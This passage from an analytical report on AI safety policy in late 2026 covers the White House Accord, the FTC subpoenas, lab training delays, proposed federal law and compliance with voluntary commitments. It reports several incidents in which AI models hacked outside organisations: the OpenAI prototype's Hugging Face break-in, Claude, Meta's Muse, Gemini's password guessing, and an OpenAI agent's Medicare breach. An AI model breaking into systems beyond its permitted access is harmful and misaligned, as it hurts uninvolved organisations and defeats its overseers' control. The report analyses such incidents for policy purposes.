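| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Mostly promises about each company's own conduct, plus outside audits and regular meetings | No |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission demands documents from Anthropic and OpenAI | Compulsory disclosure to a government agency | Yes |
| 15 October and 16 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI, announce terms for embedded evaluators | Disclosure to third parties | By private contract |
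| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | One company acting alone | No |

### OpenAI holds back a model

Any leading lab could slow down on its own at any time. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the reasons labs hadn't: competition at home and abroad, the prospect of record stock market flotations, and a White House that wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. OpenAI had already said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued.

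On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The next day, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, which "includes sometimes not training a model".

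GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks later. Outsiders can't easily tell what the halt achieved. OpenAI may have spent the time fixing the behaviour that worried its researchers, or the next version may have been nearly ready anyway. An evaluator with access to both versions could have compared them and told the public which was the case.

### The White House Accord

The Accord began with Mark Zuckerberg, who had said earlier that month that each company should judge its own risks and set its own pace. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported his role. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and circulated a draft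 before Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Huang helped gather support among the guests.

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that the Accord asks of any company training and deploying frontier models:

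1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into systems or getting access in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
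4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Only the third layer involves disclosure to an outsider. It goes further than Suleyman's definition because the auditor examines a company's precautions as well as what its models can do, and because the controls apply during training, so the audit could have covered the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The ban on unintended hacking seems to be a direct response to that incident.

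But the auditor's reports go to the company's board. The Accord doesn't require anyone to publish them or send them to the government, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the Accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditor or what standards the auditor applies. A company could comply with the Accord even if it hired a friendly firm on terms that let the company block publication.

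The Accord also has no penalties or deadlines. Trump compared it to a constitution and told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That describes Musk's peer review well, but the four layers give no company a right to inspect another. The companies did agree to meet regularly on standards, the only part of the document that amounts to coordination between labs.

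Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported several experts' doubts about the accord. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only liability, regulation and a change in the AI race itself would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, also at Southern California, was more favorable and saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room to innovate, including on safety.

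The companies were already taking or had promised some of the measures, so the Accord probably changed little at Anthropic or OpenAI. It may matter more for Meta and xAI, which have now said publicly that an outsider will check their controls. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start".

### Microsoft's absence

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was at the lunch but didn't sign. Neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD or Alex Karp of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft gave no public reason, and there is no evidence that it signed later.

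Microsoft may be missing from the signatories because it didn't count as a frontier lab. Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves, which implies that he doesn't consider Microsoft one, and Microsoft AI admits that its reasoning model doesn't lead the field. This explanation isn't entirely convincing, because Nvidia signed and is much better known for chips than for models. Signing would also have required little change from Microsoft, since its framework already provides for internal ratings and outside evaluators.

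Two weeks after Suleyman called on the top labs to coordinate, they signed a document that promised outside audits and regular meetings. His employer did not sign it, which is awkward for him whatever the reason. The decision was presumably Nadella's, so we can infer little from it about what Suleyman wanted.

### The Federal Trade Commission

A day after the lunch, the FTC, which also enforces consumer protection law, disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Accounts of its origin differ. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson started the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. AI Central, a blog critical of the leading labs, says it is only weeks old and links it to the agent incidents. Perhaps it started as a broader inquiry and turned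 towards the incidents as they emerged.

In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can use before it sues anyone. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they also cover marketing materials and that the agency plans to question top executives.

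A voluntary promise can acquire some legal force when a lab uses it in marketing. US law bans companies from deceiving consumers, so a lab that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be liable. If one of the Accord's signatories never hired an auditor, the FTC could argue that the lab had misled its customers. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to those customers, which might be difficult for a promise about board committees. States can bring similar cases under their own laws, and in October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for alleged breaches of consumer protection law.

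This is the only disclosure of the autumn that a lab couldn't refuse or edit. However, the FTC is investigating possible harm to consumers and doesn't test what unreleased models can do. Labs may also doubt the FTC's neutrality. Ferguson had accused them of "moat-digging" two weeks before the investigation became public. He also sits on the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which in Engadget's view focuses more on American leadership in AI than on regulating it.

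The FTC is also expected to examine METR, which could complicate embedded evaluation. Private confidentiality terms generally don't defeat a subpoena, so officials might obtain material Anthropic or OpenAI had removed from METR's published reports. That might benefit the public, but a lab that expects a law enforcement agency to obtain an evaluator's notes has a reason to show the evaluator less, and its employees have a reason to be careful what they say.

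### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It had paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

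Anthropic moved more than 100 extra employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it also built highly restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei thought that number was typical of what AI was finding across the industry. If so, other labs presumably have thousands of similar flaws.

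Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

METR's time horizons double about every 110 days. If the whole industry had lost 42 days, the tasks models can manage would be about 23% shorter, since 2^(−42/110) ≈ 0.77. A loss of two or three days makes them only 1% or 2% shorter.

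The estimate is probably so low because Anthropic's rivals can carry on and Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during its pause. Any forecast this precise depends heavily on its assumptions, but this one would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the pause to slow the frontier by close to six weeks. The estimate also covers only one of the possible benefits. The security fixes and extra alignment work make Anthropic's own models safer even if no other lab pauses.

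The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic much with investors either. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A one-day change in share price has many causes, so this is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will always punish a lab for being careful.

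### A law to replace the promises

Amodei also wanted Congress to act, and proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use one internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that the government licenses, test models. Regulators can block a commercial release, or internal training and use, if the risk is unacceptable.
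3. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access check each company's safety practices.
4. The law limits recursive self-improvement.
5. The law controls the pace of development by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The second principle covers what happens when a third party finds a model dangerous, which Suleyman's sentence left out. It also covers internal use. Amodei wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and didn't think complying with it should protect a company from lawsuits over carelessness.

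thezvi supports most of this but doubts that it will bite. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game, and he accuses Anthropic of having written one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping another as its real policy. On testing, he points out that the major labs already test their models and let outsiders do so, and that the difficulty is making the results count. The power to block a release would do that, if a regulator was willing to use it against a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

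OpenAI wants federal legislation too. Lehane named two efforts it backs, one from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and another from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. In September Kitson thought AI regulation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year, because the House was about to leave for the November elections and would then be busy with military spending. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* notes that Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said in the week of the Accord that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety.

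### Losing to China

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. On the day of the Accord he described AI as a race against China with no second place. The two countries had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he made clear that he didn't want to cooperate much further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, since America was leading.

That remark can support the opposite conclusion, because a country that leads "by a lot", as Trump put it, has room to give up some of its lead for safety. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If every US lab stopped for six weeks, the country would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and it would lose much less if only one lab stopped. Amodei also argued in September that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic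 advantage, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the superpowers could count each other's missiles from satellites, and nobody can yet count China's training runs that way. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI.

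Trump softened a little in the autumn. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His concern about falling behind China is a stronger objection to pacing than to disclosure. An American lab loses little time to China by telling an American institute how well its model can hack, although Chinese spies could then steal the information from the institute as well.

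### Each company for itself

Huang and Zuckerberg object on different grounds. Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that both have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products. The Accord that Zuckerberg drafted starts from the same idea. Huang also favours vigorous competition. He replied "That's called competition" when CNBC asked him whether it was robbery to train a model on a rival's outputs.

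The point is sensible, since a lab knows its own models best and should not be able to blame a committee when they go wrong. But Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion even though it wasn't an OpenAI customer. A company that bears only part of the cost of its accidents will spend too little on preventing them, however responsible its managers feel. Huang also has a clear commercial interest, since Nvidia expects to sell about twice as many chips next year as this year, and a general slowdown could reduce that.

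In September David Sacks, the former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. By December both had done so to some extent, which makes it harder to dismiss their alarm as an election stunt. But if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, a delay by one lab barely slows progress at the frontier, which is why the two labs had asked for help.

### Rules that shut out smaller rivals

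AI Central makes the most detailed case that the labs are protecting themselves from competition. It cites the Accord's suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so a law based on the Accord would cost them almost nothing. Smaller companies, independent researchers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to build these from scratch.

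The worry about who wrote the text is fair, since six large companies shouldn't draft the rules for their own industry. Whether the rules would shut anyone out depends on whom they cover. The Accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and a company that can afford to train one can afford an auditor and a board committee. A law could also exempt smaller firms. SB 53, for example, exempts them from its heaviest duties.

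Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because the Accord calls for companies to monitor their models during deployment, and a developer can't monitor a model that strangers are running on their own computers. If Congress copied that wording into law without an exception for open models, it could effectively ban the most capable ones. Some people would welcome such a ban on safety grounds, but Congress ought to decide on it openly rather than as a side effect of copying the Accord's wording.

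Amodei's principles are unlikely to be only an attempt to keep out competitors, because they could stop Anthropic from selling its own best model. Mandatory tests, licensed evaluators and the power to block models would cost far more than the Accord does. They would also apply to Anthropic first, because its models are among the most likely to reach any threshold.

### What have voluntary promises delivered?

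Labs had made similar agreements before the Accord. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Suleyman's Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in 2024.

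The companies made eight commitments, which included testing models before release with the help of outsiders, sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, protecting unreleased models from theft, and publicly reporting what models can and can't do. They had promised most of what Suleyman asked for three years earlier. The newer Accord is weaker on one point, because it has no equivalent of the promise to report capabilities publicly.

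*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

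These scores don't mean that companies broke half their promises. A company that guards its weights well but never describes how would score zero, even though it has a decent reason to withhold a description that could help a thief. The method can also be too generous, because it gives credit for what companies say they do. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting each commitment in a form that others can verify, a step the Accord doesn't include.

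The incidents of 2026 are a harder test of the promise to share information about risks, because disclosing them would embarrass each company. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face had detected it. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it didn't name. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during testing by Irregular, after a configuration error gave the model internet access. No law required these disclosures, and OpenAI's may well have encouraged the other two, which followed within about two weeks.

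Google was slower to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May during a test of the model's cyber capabilities, guessing passwords in one case and finding them in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this on 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

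In the Google and Hugging Face cases, someone outside the lab already knew something or had started asking questions. Anthropic's review is the best counterexample because nobody seems to have been about to expose it, though every lab must have expected questions after OpenAI's announcement. A government that relied on such promises would have learned only in September what the models of May and June could do, and by then the labs had better models.
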